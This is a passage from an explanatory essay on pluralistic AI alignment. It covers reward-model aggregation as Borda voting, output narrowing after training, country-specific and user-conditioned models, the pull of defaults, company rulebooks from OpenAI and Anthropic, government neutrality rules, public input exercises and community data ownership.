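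As a description of all the raters together, 76% is accurate. The trouble starts when developers train the language model to produce answers with high scores. To keep it from changing too much, they subtract a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, give the standard solution to this problem. With two possible answers and a penalty of weight $\lambda$, it reduces to

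$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_0(A)}{\pi_0(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\lambda}$$

where $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of giving an answer and $\pi$ is the trained model's. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and the penalty weight is 0.25, the odds of A become (0.76/0.24)⁴, or about 101 to 1. The trained model recommends the job about 99% of the time. It does so for everyone, including group 2, whose members chose that answer only 20% of the time.

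With a penalty weight of 1, the model would have given A 76% of the time, as often as the raters chose it. The near-certainty comes from optimising hard for a moderate majority. With a lower weight of 0.05, the model would give A about 98% of the time even if the majority for A were only 55%.

If the reward model has the rater's group as an input, it learns a separate reward difference for each group. For group 1, the trained model gives A more than 99.9% of the time. For group 2, the odds are 4⁴, or 256 to 1, in favour of B, so its members get B over 99% of the time.

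### Pooled preferences as an election

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the training data *hidden context*. The rater's identity is one example. They proved that when raters compare randomly chosen pairs and there is enough data, a standard reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*, a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that raters prefer it to the alternatives:

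$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} p(a,b)$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of possible answers and $p(a,b)$ is the share of comparisons, across all raters, in which $a$ beats $b$. Training on pooled preferences therefore amounts to holding a vote among the raters, even if developers don't think of it that way.

This election does not measure how much each choice matters to the person making it. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which is aid for low-income students. Suppose that mentioning the grant makes an answer one point less useful to each of 80 richer students and 20 points more useful to each of 20 poorer students (invented figures). The net gain is 320 points, but 80 of the 100 students prefer the answer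 without the grant, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking of options by average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. Developers need other information, such as who the raters are or how strongly they feel. But a system that gave full weight to strength of feeling could cater to the people with the most extreme preferences.

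Pooling doesn't always favour the majority either. Suppose there is also an answer C, which tells the user to let the parents decide, and that 60% of raters rank the answers A, B, C while the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other answers 60% of the time. B beats A 40% of the time and C every time, which averages 70%, so B gets the highest score even though most raters prefer A. Without C, A would have won, so the result depends on which answers developers show to raters as well as on who the raters are.

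Raters can also exploit the rule. If the 60% falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would win. Borda counts are known for rewarding this tactic. A paid rater who sees a few unrelated pairs would have trouble using it, but an organised group that rates many answers on one topic might succeed.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that gives each answer a range of scores instead of a single number. Developers can tell from a wide range that raters disagreed for some unrecorded reason, but they still have to find out who disagreed and why.

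### Three kinds of pluralism, and whose views count

Researchers working on *pluralistic alignment* try to make AI systems serve people whose values and preferences differ. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) distinguish three aims, each leading to a different reply to the question about the job.

*Overton pluralism* means giving the whole range of reasonable answers. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of political ideas that the public considers acceptable. The assistant might explain that some people take the job and pay for more help at home, some stay, and some ask their parents to move with them, and then give the case for each. An interface could also assign each answer to a different persona. An answer counts as reasonable if a substantial part of the population agrees with it or if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive.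 Somebody has to decide which answers qualify, and including bad ones creates a false balance between them and the good ones.

*Steerable pluralism* means faithfully adopting a particular perspective when asked. If the user says that duty to parents comes first, the assistant takes that as its starting point and might look for similar jobs within an hour's drive. Asking for a broad perspective, such as "answer as a Japanese person would", can produce a stereotype.

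*Distributional pluralism* means giving each answer as often as some population gives it. If 50% of that population would take the job, 30% would stay and 20% would move their parents, the assistant gives these answers in about the same proportions across many conversations. This is useful for simulating a survey but a strange way to give advice, since each user gets one answer picked, in effect, at random. It also reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity.

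Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that one model may not be able to satisfy all three definitions. The trained model in the worked example recommends the job 99% of the time, so it doesn't match its raters' 76%, and it doesn't present the alternatives. It might still be steerable if it argues well for staying when a user asks it to.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (October 2026) also asked whose judgments should serve as the reference. The same three aims can apply to a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup, and success at one level can conceal failure at another. In their example, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model reverses the two rates. Its overall rate of 50% matches the population's, but its rate for each group is off by 60 percentage points.

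Their review covers 70 works, of which 29 specify both a pluralistic aim and an actual group of people to measure it against. None of the 29 tests whether a model covers the range of views within a particular country or subgroup. To run such a test, an evaluator could ask Black older adults which answers they find reasonable, then check whether an assistant includes those answers. The focus group members who disagreed about Redd Foxx would probably give a wide range of answers. Who should choose the raters and reference groups is a separate question of authority.

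### How much training narrows a model's answers

The arithmetic implies that training will make a model's answers less varied. Ghosh and colleagues state in their review of chatbot design that models had about 50% less *entropy* after alignment. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible answers, and it is zero if the model always gives the same one.

The figure comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who tested models from three families (LLaMA, Gemma and GPT-3) on international opinion questions and a personality questionnaire. They write that the models had 100% more entropy before alignment, which is equivalent to half as much afterward. The drop is a little smaller in their detailed results, where a simple average of the listed entropies falls by about 40%.

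People's own answers are the better comparison. On the opinion questions, the entropy of the public's answers, a measure of how varied they are, was between 0.96 and 0.99 in Japan, the United States and Germany. The models ranged from 1.19 to 1.40 before alignment and from 0.51 to 1.15 after it, and only one aligned model stayed above the human figures. So the models generally went from more varied than people to less varied. Most also moved further from the public's answers. The distance between Google's Gemma and Japanese opinion, for instance, rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match. GPT-3 hardly moved on opinions and came closer to people on the personality questionnaire.

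These results reflect all the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, not just preference training. Two of the aligned models had only learned to imitate example answers, a stage known as *supervised fine-tuning*. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026) measures the stages separately for Tulu 3, an open model. The raw model's answers to a values survey were 1.22 times as spread out as people's. Supervised fine-tuning cut that ratio by 0.63 and preference training then raised it by 0.05, so the narrowing in this model came from supervised fine-tuning.

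*Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) followed the open model OLMo 2 through its training stages and found that it moved closer to people's answers on the World Values Survey but further away on two other datasets. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) found that raw models predicted human behaviour slightly better than their finished versions in almost every comparison. In newer generations of the Chinese model Qwen, the raw versions improved, but the gap between raw and finished versions widened.

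Less variety in a model's answers can be an improvement. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) put 200 factual questions to a Qwen model ten times each. The raw model gave an average of 9.26 distinct replies per question, judged by their wording, and the finished model gave 3.58. Someone who asks whether a medicine is safe with grapefruit wants the same answer each time. Less variety does harm when it removes answers that some people have good reason to want.

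A model that gives everyone similar answers may still have information about how people's views differ. According to *Emulate or Estimate?* (2026), post-trained models are better at estimating how opinion divides in a population, but worse at producing answers that vary as people's do. A model might therefore report correctly that a quarter of people would turn down a job to stay near their parents, and still advise everyone to take it. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) cites research in which raising the *temperature*, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, could not recover the variety lost in training.

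### What country-specific training keeps

If pooling is the problem, developers could train on one population at a time. The PLURAL dataset, which Agarwal and colleagues released in July 2026, makes this possible for 20 countries. It has about 500,000 comparisons between replies, based on the survey answers of 100 people from each country. The researchers used it to train the country-specific versions of Llama whose advice came closer to their countries' values.

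Much of this improvement came from the survey answers. In a test for India, Agarwal and colleagues compared 5,000 examples based on real respondents with about 5,000 that language models had written for invented Indian personas. Training on the real respondents' examples reduced the model's error by 18.1%, compared with 7.0% for the invented personas. The gains also depended on the model. Training two versions of Qwen on the Brazilian data reduced their errors by only 6.0% and 6.7%.

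But the trained models stayed much more alike than the countries. Agarwal and colleagues scored both on nine cultural dimensions, each on a scale from 1 to 7. Two countries differed by 0.494 points on average and two models by only 0.089, so the models kept about 18% of the variation. The model for Japan had moved towards Japan and the model for Brazil towards Brazil, but someone who asked both about the job would probably get similar advice. (The countries' scores come from a study of middle managers, who may not be typical of their compatriots.)

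The training method was partly responsible. Agarwal and colleagues used *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts a model to raters' choices without a separate reward model. When they instead trained the model to imitate the preferred replies, it kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. The data therefore contained differences between countries that the model did not learn from preference training, although 30% is still low.

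Training on groups can also erase disagreement within them. The most accurate model in *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, a version of Tulu 3 trained on survey answers, correctly predicted 57.9% of responses but kept only half of the spread in human answers. Training had pushed it towards the most common answer for each type of person. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) describes how this happens. When developers turn a group's survey answers into comparisons, they mark the most popular answer as preferred and every other answer as rejected, including those that a large minority chose. In the worked example, a fifth of group 2's choices favoured the job, but a model trained for group 2 would almost never recommend it.

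### Community models, group rewards and reweighting

Some researchers keep communities separate by giving each its own model. Ghosh and colleagues describe Modular Pluralism, a 2024 system in which a general model works with a pool of smaller models, each trained on text from a different cultural or political community. The general model can summarise what they all write, select the most relevant model or combine their probabilities. These options correspond roughly to Overton, steerable and distributional pluralism. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attempt to replace the pool with a single small model trained to set out several perspectives itself.

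A pool of models cannot represent a community that developers left out. Wu and Bodhwani also point out that if every model gets equal weight, the result depends on how developers divide people into groups. If they split one religious community into two models and give another only one, the divided community gets twice the influence, even though nobody's views have changed.

Developers can instead train separate reward models. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the usual method, which groups raters by demographics or by the pattern of their choices and fits a reward model to each group. Small groups supply little data, so *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) starts from a global reward model. It drops comparisons on which a country's raters agree with the global model, since these add nothing specific to the country. It also gives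 less weight to comparisons on which they disagree sharply, to keep the country's model from becoming too biased. But a sharp disagreement may reflect a rater's mistake, a prejudice or the kind of cultural difference that a separate model is most useful for capturing, and the size of the disagreement doesn't show which.

Separate reward models are also expensive, and they require developers to collect sensitive information about raters. *MixDPO* (2026) avoids group labels by allowing for differences in how strongly people hold their preferences. It reports that this preserved subgroups' preferences better while overall results stayed competitive. *APPA* (2026) keeps the groups but trains one shared model, adjusting each group's weight according to how well the model has served it so far. In most configurations tested, results improved both for the worst-served group and on average.

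Reweighting has a limit, as the worked example shows. The table lists how often members of each group would get their preferred answer under four policies. The penalty weight is the same wherever it applies.

| Policy | How often the model gives A | Group 1 gets its preferred answer | Group 2 gets its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool all raters | 99% for everyone | 89% | 21% |
| Give both groups equal weight | 69% for everyone | 65% | 39% |
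| Do the best for the worse-served group | 50% for everyone | 50% | 50% |
| Use the group as an input | Over 99% for group 1, under 1% for group 2 | 90% | 80% |

When the model gives everyone the same mix of answers, group 2 can gain only if group 1 loses. Giving the model the group as an input raises group 2's figure from 21% to 80% without lowering group 1's. Real training can sometimes improve results for both the worst-served group and the average, as in *APPA*, presumably because a real model starts out worse for some groups than it has to be.

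### One model or one default

People who object to a single model for the whole world may mean that no single model can serve everyone, or that no single default answer can. A default answer is one the model gives without any information about the user. The worked example supports only the second claim, because the same model did well for both groups once it had the group as an input.

Real models might behave differently if training them towards one set of values also makes them worse at expressing others. Dierking and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4. They used multiple-choice questions about everyday decisions, with each option reflecting one side of a cultural dimension, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained copies of each model towards one side, then asked new questions, some neutral and some with an instruction to answer from a stated side.

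During supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all the neutral questions after seeing a small fraction of the data. They also defaulted to that side in free-form answers and on questions about work and family, which the researchers had left out of training.

The models also became harder to steer. At first they followed instructions for either side well, but as training continued they increasingly gave the trained side's answer whichever side the instruction named. This happened under supervised fine-tuning and both methods of preference training. In most failures, the model could no longer identify which option matched the requested view. Only rarely did it identify the option but not choose it. Free-form answers remained steerable for longer, so some models that had stopped choosing the opposing option could still argue for it in their own words.

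The damage was repairable, which weakens the support this result gives to the claim that one model cannot serve everyone. Dierking and colleagues took the final versions of Llama, which had almost lost the ability to follow the opposing side, and briefly trained them to recognise which option expressed which view. Both recognition and steering rose to over 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained defaults. Part of the recovery may come from the similar wording of the two tasks. The original training was deliberately one-sided, so the experiment doesn't measure how much commercial models have lost.

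In the PLURAL results, training a copy of the model for each country worked much better than telling the original model where the user came from. This does not show that separate models are better than a shared one, because Agarwal and colleagues did not train one model on all the countries with the user's country as an input, which would be the fair comparison.

The evidence therefore supports the claim about default answers but not the claim about models. A default fails when it gives everyone the same recommendation on a matter where users differ. A default of setting out the main options, or of asking a question before advising, can serve both groups without any information about them. A single default is also right for common limits, such as refusing to explain how to hit a child.

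Developers could also stop the default from becoming so one-sided. Dierking and colleagues propose that developers set a target mix of views on a given dimension and penalise the model in training when its answers drift from it. In a preliminary test in two settings, the model moved closer to the target on one dimension, while ordinary reward training pushed it to one side on another. The developer still has to choose the mix, and each user still gets whichever view the model happens to produce.

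### What the model needs to know about the user

*Conditioning* a model means giving it information about the user and letting its answer depend on that information. A group label is the most obvious choice, but it can miss many people's preferences, as the worked example shows. Suppose the raters are 1,000 people with fixed preferences, and 240 of them prefer to stay near their parents, 80 in group 1 and 160 in group 2. If the model advises everyone to take the job, those 240 people get the wrong advice. If it uses the group label, it advises group 1 to take the job and group 2 to stay. That is wrong for the 80 people in group 1 who want to stay and the 40 in group 2 who want to go, or 120 in total. If each person states a preference and the model uses it, nobody gets the wrong advice.

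The label is also worth using only when the model can be fairly sure of it. Let *q* be the probability that a user belongs to group 2. Answer B is the better guess only if the chance that the user prefers A is below one half:

$$0.9(1-q) + 0.2q < 0.5 \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad q > 0.57$$

In the earlier invented example, a classifier guessed identity from a voice, and only about 55% of the people it flagged belonged to the community. The model would do better to ignore that classifier's flag.

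Two groups that disagree about moving away from ageing parents may agree about how to negotiate a salary, so a group label can matter for one question and be irrelevant to another. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend testing models on questions where real groups barely differ, to check that the label doesn't change those answers. They also want evaluators to compare the answers a model gives when it has the label with what members of the group actually chose, because a large change in an answer may be a move towards a stereotype.

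Some methods learn about the person directly. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* describes systems that treat each user's reward as a mixture of a few shared components and estimate the mixture from a handful of the user's choices. For the job question, one component might favour answers that put family first and another might favour ambition. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes a related method, PAL, which uses *ideal-point models* from political science. These models place people and options in the same space and predict that each person will prefer the option closest to them.

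These methods don't require the user's race or nationality, and they could serve many of the 120 people, in both groups, who got the wrong answer from the group label. But they do require a record of the user's choices, which raises privacy concerns, and that record has to be relevant to the question. Someone's choices between news summaries are weak evidence of what they owe their parents. Even someone who has always put family first may have parents who want them to take the job. The assistant can ask what the user would regret more, and whether they have talked to their parents about it.

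## Who sets the defaults

If an assistant asks about a user's parents before recommending a job in another city, it does so because somebody decided it should. That decision matters more if users rarely change the default.

### How strongly a default pulls

Most research on defaults concerns forms and similar choices in which one option is already ticked. Behavioral Scientist's *Defaults Are Not the Same by Default* summarises a meta-analysis of 58 studies with 73,675 participants. Preselecting an option shifted people's decisions by an average of 0.63 to 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points when there are two options.

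To see where this figure comes from, suppose people would split evenly if neither option had a tick. If $\Phi(x)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $x$, a shift of 0.68 gives

$$\Phi(0.34) - \Phi(-0.34) \approx 0.633 - 0.367 \approx 0.27$$

About 63% of people would choose option A if the form preselected it, but only 37% would if the form preselected B. Roughly a quarter of people would therefore change their choice depending on which option the designer preselected.

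The effect varied a lot between studies. It was stronger when people read the default as a recommendation or as the normal state of affairs, and an assistant's standard voice can easily seem like both. It also seems stronger in Western countries than in Eastern ones, so a company can't assume a default will influence people equally in every market.

In *The Limits of Defaults*, White, Jiang and Albarracín (2021) found in four experiments that a default had a bigger advantage when people had to decide quickly. When they had longer, the advantage was trivial or absent. Slow decisions are difficult in spoken conversation because a listener has to remember the voices or suggestions while choosing between them.

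These figures may understate how strongly an assistant's defaults influence users, because someone filling in a form sees the alternatives, while a user who never opens the settings doesn't know what they are. Public figures on how many people change their assistant's voice, language or personality are hard to find. They would also be easy to misread, since the Indian interviewee who abandoned an accent that felt like mockery would count as a satisfied user of the default.

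In 2021, Apple stopped preselecting a female voice for Siri in English and began asking people to choose a voice during set-up. A company can't do the same for advice, because it would have to ask new users about marriage, money, religion and their parents before they had used the assistant.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic write down

The current version of OpenAI's model specification, the Model Spec, rests on five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI announced it on 29 October 2026 in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Spec and sets the boundaries. Businesses that build on the model direct their own applications within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the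 limits set by OpenAI and the business.

Some rules in OpenAI's Model Spec are harder to change than others, as *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains in comparing the new text with the old. Root-level rules can come only from the Spec itself. Users can override user-level principles, but only explicitly. Guidelines are weaker and can give way to hints in the conversation. Most rules are defaults that users and businesses can change, according to *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026).

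One of the stronger defaults is to approach questions objectively. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user would like it. If a woman mentions her church while asking whether her father should move in with her, the model should not give a religious answer unless she asks for one. This protects her from being stereotyped, but she has to request an answer that reflects her outlook, while someone whose outlook matches the default does not.

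OpenAI also wants the model to use past conversations, memories and other context to infer what people prefer. As Mowshowitz summarises the new guidance, the model should adjust to this context without overgeneralising from it, and should work it in silently or naturally where possible. In practice, the two rules are hard to separate. The woman's church is evidence both of what matters to her and of what she would like to hear. If the model uses it silently, she can't tell whether the response reflects her views or a guess about them. An opening such as "since you mentioned your church" would be clumsier, but it would let her correct a wrong assumption.

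The Spec also has a new default of following relevant social norms. This is sensible for drafting a wedding toast, but it gives much less guidance when the norms of the user's family, workplace and country conflict, because somebody still has to decide which of them are relevant. OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model may point out what the user might regret later, but it should not treat that prediction as a decision the user has already made.

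OpenAI retired most of its detailed style guidance in the same update and left style to adapt to what people prefer. Mowshowitz objects that the company treated passages on loving humanity and being curious as style and cut them back, and he argues that loving humanity is not a style. If a developer classifies a value as style, a change to it looks routine and will attract little debate.

Anthropic calls its document a constitution. The version it published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on character and judgement than on rules, and Mowshowitz thinks this contrast with OpenAI has widened. The layers of control are much the same as OpenAI's, in that Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses adjust Claude's behaviour within them, and users adjust it further within what the business allows.

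Anthropic wants Claude, by default, to handle contested political questions like a professional who deals with the public, presenting the main views fairly, using neutral terms and generally keeping its own opinions to itself. A business can change this default, for example to produce one-sided arguments for debate practice. Anthropic also asks Claude to act in ways that people from many traditions and worldviews could reasonably accept, and to be wary of flattening the differences between them. This resembles Gabriel's search for principles that people can endorse for different reasons. Both approaches work better for setting limits than for giving advice.

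Constantin notes that Microsoft published its own rulebook in September 2026. Outsiders can find a rule they dislike in a published rulebook and argue against it, which they can't do with a reward model. But a published rule only describes how a company intends its model to behave, and OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec.

### Businesses, clinicians and language menus

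The business that deploys a model can narrow all of this through the system prompt. If a home-care company tells its assistant to discuss only the company's own services, the woman may hear about nurses and meal deliveries but not about moving her father in with her. She can't override the instruction and probably won't know it exists.

Sometimes someone other than the user should set the default. In Green and colleagues' redesigned recovery programme, a clinician picks the version that suits the patient's mobility, because a patient who chose the wrong one could get hurt. The patient could still choose the accent and music, since these don't affect the safety of the exercises.

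Product teams decide which languages and varieties people can choose from. *Alexa, Google Assistant, and Siri’s language options* treats these menus as a company's language policy, a term usually applied to governments, which have traditionally managed public language, often to build a nation. Technology companies add languages for commercial reasons, so small or poor communities may wait a long time for theirs.

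In February 2025, Google Assistant offered 60 language options, Siri 41 and Alexa 18. Google's list included Nigerian English and Siri's included South African English, but Alexa had no African variety of English. Most of Alexa's bilingual settings paired another language with English. A family in Los Angeles could speak both Spanish and English to it, but none of the three assistants offered Quechua for a family in Lima that spoke it alongside Spanish.

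### Governments as customers and rule-makers

In July 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles. The first, "truth-seeking", covers factual accuracy and openness about uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", means developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. The order gives diversity, equity and inclusion as its main example of an ideology to keep out. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts and to ask sellers for documents about how their models work.

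The order covers only what the government buys, though a company may find it cheaper to sell everyone the same model. Its wording allows a model to adopt a viewpoint on request. It barely addresses the values a model learns from its training text without anyone intending it, which may be most of the model's values.

Neutrality is also hard to measure. Ghosh and colleagues cite research in which most larger models leaned slightly left on average, but a single model could lean right on immigration and left on reproductive rights, which an average score would hide. The language of the question also matters. In another study they cite, Google's Bard declined to answer questions about Vladimir Putin asked in Russian but answered them in English, so an English-only test would have missed the difference.

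A government that requires neutrality has to decide which views count as ideology, so it chooses part of the default. Other governments prescribe values more directly. China, for example, has required generative AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" since August 2023.

A country can also build its own model. Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Living constitutions*, using Denmark as their example. Large companies design their models for use everywhere, which in the paper's view makes them "fully accountable nowhere". A national programme has a public mandate and can write down the values it wants. If it doesn't write them down, its model may inherit the norms of commercial models.

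Wu and Bodhwani warn that a model built for one country may reproduce what its developers take to be the dominant norm there and miss disagreement within the country. They add that religious, linguistic and other communities often cross borders. A Danish model could suit most Danes but serve Greenlanders in Copenhagen badly.

### Asking the public

Anthropic made an early attempt to share the decision in 2023, with Collective Constitutional AI. Working with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, it asked about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. The voting software sorted participants into groups with similar opinions, and Anthropic kept the proposals that had support across the groups.

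Anthropic then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. About half of the ideas in the two documents overlapped, but the public's placed more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people. The model trained on the public's constitution was about as capable as the other and showed less bias on a test covering nine kinds of social stereotype. Anthropic kept its own constitution for its products, but in 2024 it added a principle from the project on respect for disability rights.

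*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) takes the public model's performance as a sign that more democratic methods could work. It also points out that the chosen principles apply to every user, including those who disagreed with some or all of them. Even a statement with 80% support in every group is imposed on the fifth of each group that did not support it. And because Anthropic left out the statements that divided participants, such as whether an AI should put the common good above individual rights, the contested values still depended on the developer's own choices and the training text rather than on the vote.

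OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries, a third of them in the United States, each reviewed between five and 20 requests on which reasonable people might want different answers. Participants ranked four possible replies to each request, explained their ranking in their own language if they wished, and wrote criteria for a good reply. They did not read the Model Spec. OpenAI had a model, GPT-5 Thinking, rank the same replies according to the Spec and compared its rankings with theirs.

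People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% counts pairs of replies, random guessing would produce 50% agreement. OpenAI also acknowledges that the ranking model had earlier training on human preferences, which probably influenced how it interpreted the Spec. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training rather than from the Spec.

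OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals, an automated method and having a researcher read the responses as a whole. The researcher noticed, for example, that participants would value a model that picked up on indirect signs of suicidal intent. The automated method missed this. Internal reviewers then adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that guidance on political content was among the parts that changed.

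OpenAI did not show participants its final proposals, so nobody checked whether they recognised their own views in them. The company gives a fair reason for not simply adopting the crowd's preferences. People compared replies to one request at a time and had no cause to think about issues such as political persuasion on a mass scale. But this left the decision with OpenAI, which was less likely to adopt changes to rules higher in its hierarchy.

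Beltoft and colleagues recommend that every such project state how much power participants have. They borrow a scale from the planner Sherry Arnstein, which runs from participation staged to approve a decision already made, through consultation, to real control. Both companies' projects count as consultation. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), OpenAI said it hoped more people would "help shape" AI, a phrase that could describe almost any point on the scale.

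*Living constitutions* proposes a procedure that would give participants more power and, unusually, include the losing side's position in the document. Members of the public suggest changes, and a deliberative body labels each provision *settled*, *underdetermined* or *contested*. A provision is settled if nobody has a serious objection, and underdetermined if the matter is deliberately left open, for example because laws differ between countries. It is contested if, after informed discussion, a recognisable constituency still disagrees about values rather than facts. For contested provisions, the document contains a majority and a minority version with equal standing, and the same body drafts both so that the minority's isn't worse written.

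A contested provision on duty to one's parents might have one version that prioritizes care by the family and another that prioritizes everyone's independence. Beltoft and colleagues let developers decide whether the model presents both, uses the majority version unless the user asks for the other, or passes the question to a person. Keeping the losing versions also makes the process easier to audit, because anyone could see if one community lost every time the constitution changed.

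No citizens have tried the procedure. Beltoft and colleagues simulated it and found that the constitution stayed stable even if half the public acted in bad faith, provided that 75% of the seats in the deliberative body went to people of good intent. Much depends on that condition. If organisers drew 12 members by lottery from a public in which half had bad intentions, the chance of getting at least nine with good intentions would be

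$$\frac{220 + 66 + 12 + 1}{2^{12}} \approx 7\%$$

They would need a way to select for good faith, and whoever did the selecting would gain considerable power. *Living constitutions* acknowledges the related problem that the people who design a participatory process make choices about it before anyone has authorised them to.

### Who keeps the recordings

Communities can also take control of the data. In Project Elevate Black Voices, researchers at Howard University, a historically Black university in Washington, collected speech to improve automatic recognition of African American English. Google paid for the project. Gloria Washington of Howard and Courtney Heldreth of Google came up with the idea. Heldreth also worked on several of the studies of Black users' experiences.

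According to Washingtonian magazine, more than 530 African Americans in 32 states answered questions about topics such as their hobbies. They received up to $599 for taking part over three weeks. A Black-owned company transcribed the resulting 600 hours of recordings. Lucretia Williams, who led the work at Howard, wanted to avoid the common pattern in which researchers gain more from a study than participants do.

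Howard kept ownership of the recordings so that it could prevent uses that would invade participants' privacy or otherwise harm them. In August 2025, only Google and historically Black colleges and universities that applied for access for a specific project could use them. Liang and Wassink's survey left open the question of who should own such recordings. Howard's ownership is one answer, and it gives the community's institution more control than an ordinary data purchase would.

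If only Google can use the recordings commercially, they won't help Siri or Alexa understand anyone better. Opening them to every company would help more users but weaken Howard's control. Howard can turn down a new application, but owning the recordings doesn't give it a say in which voice Google's assistant uses by default. It is also difficult to remove someone's speech from a recogniser after training.

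### Expertise and consent

Developers, doctors and linguists can claim authority because they know things that users don't. For general facts and many medical ones, that claim is hard to dispute. Nobody should vote on whether potassium is safe for people with kidney disease. Experts can be wrong, as they were with the old kidney formula, but other experts corrected that error with better data.

Knowing the facts does not qualify someone to set another person's priorities. A cardiologist can explain what a smaller bowl of gumbo would do for a patient's blood pressure but has no special insight into how much the family recipe matters. Engineers who train models well have no better claim to decide how much people owe their parents. Experts' authority therefore ends at about the point where the defaults in advice become controversial.

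Research on defaults undermines much of the argument that users consent to a company's defaults because they can change the settings or leave. If people would otherwise split evenly between two options, 63% accept whichever one the designer preselects. About a quarter of people would therefore accept either option as the default, so their acceptance is weak evidence of what they want. Switching to another company helps only if its defaults are different.

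Consent is more convincing when someone actively chooses from a good set of options, as users do when they pick Siri's voice during set-up. Even then, consent covers only the person who chooses. A father can accept an assistant's approach to discipline on his own behalf but not on his child's, so shared moral limits have to apply whatever the user has agreed to.

### Deliberation and its unequal speakers

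In public deliberation, unlike expert judgement or consumer choice, people who will live with a decision give one another reasons and may change their minds. *Cultural Adaptation in Large Language Models for Political Discourse* (2026) summarises the theory that such discussion makes a decision legitimate if it is inclusive, and cites research in which people's opinions improved when they had balanced information and time to reflect. Neither company's exercise quite met this standard, because Anthropic's participants voted on short statements and OpenAI's worked alone to rank replies.

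Discussion also favours people who are good at it. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) points out that deliberation depends on language, so it can reinforce existing imbalances of power and narrow the range of views that affect the outcome. Someone who feels they must code-switch to get an answer from a voice assistant may feel the same in a meeting about how voice assistants should work. Language models could help by translating or summarising contributions, but a model that already favours some ways of speaking could distort the debate about its own defaults.

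Organisers can reduce these inequalities, for example by letting participants use their own dialect. But in a national assembly that mirrors the population, a small community will still be a small minority on every question, including those that affect it most.

### Who speaks for a divided group

Community control lets the people most affected by the defaults set them. It has an obvious appeal for Black users, because the people who built voice assistants didn't hear enough Black speech. But particular people would have to decide for the community, and its members may disagree, as members of one focus group did even about the comedian Redd Foxx.

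Universities, churches and advocacy organisations can speak for a community because they have offices, staff and people with time for meetings. Their members may have more education and money than the community as a whole, as the focus-group participants did. Howard is a natural choice to look after recordings of Black speech, but its researchers might not want the same assistant as the lower-income older adults in Chicago and Detroit. The minority versions in *Living constitutions* have a similar weakness, because they include a view only if it belongs to a constituency, and an organised group can prove that it exists much more easily than people who share a view but have never met.

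A survey can reach people whom no organisation represents, but it often includes too few members of small groups to measure their views reliably. If the American third of OpenAI's participants matched the national population, it included about 40 Black Americans. Even if all 40 had answered the same yes-or-no question, the margin of error would have been about 15 percentage points either way. Only a handful would have been older Black women, too few to show how their views divided.

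Community control also creates minorities within the community. Suppose 200 of an assistant's 1,000 users belong to a community. Of these, 120 want its advice to put family duty first, while the other 80, like nearly everyone outside the community, want it to put independence first. A single default of independence fails the 120. If the community's representatives set a separate default of family duty, it serves the 120 but fails the 80. Overall, 40 more users get the default they want, but the 80 now have to argue against advice that is presented as representing them.

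How much this matters depends on what the default controls and how easily a member can opt out of it. Someone who dislikes the community's chosen voice can change it in a few seconds. A gay teenager in a religious household is in a much harder position if community leaders have decided that the assistant should discourage talk of homosexuality, because changing the setting on the kitchen speaker could reveal what the teenager is trying to keep private. The right to an accurate and confidential answer therefore can't depend on the leaders' approval or on a visible change of settings.
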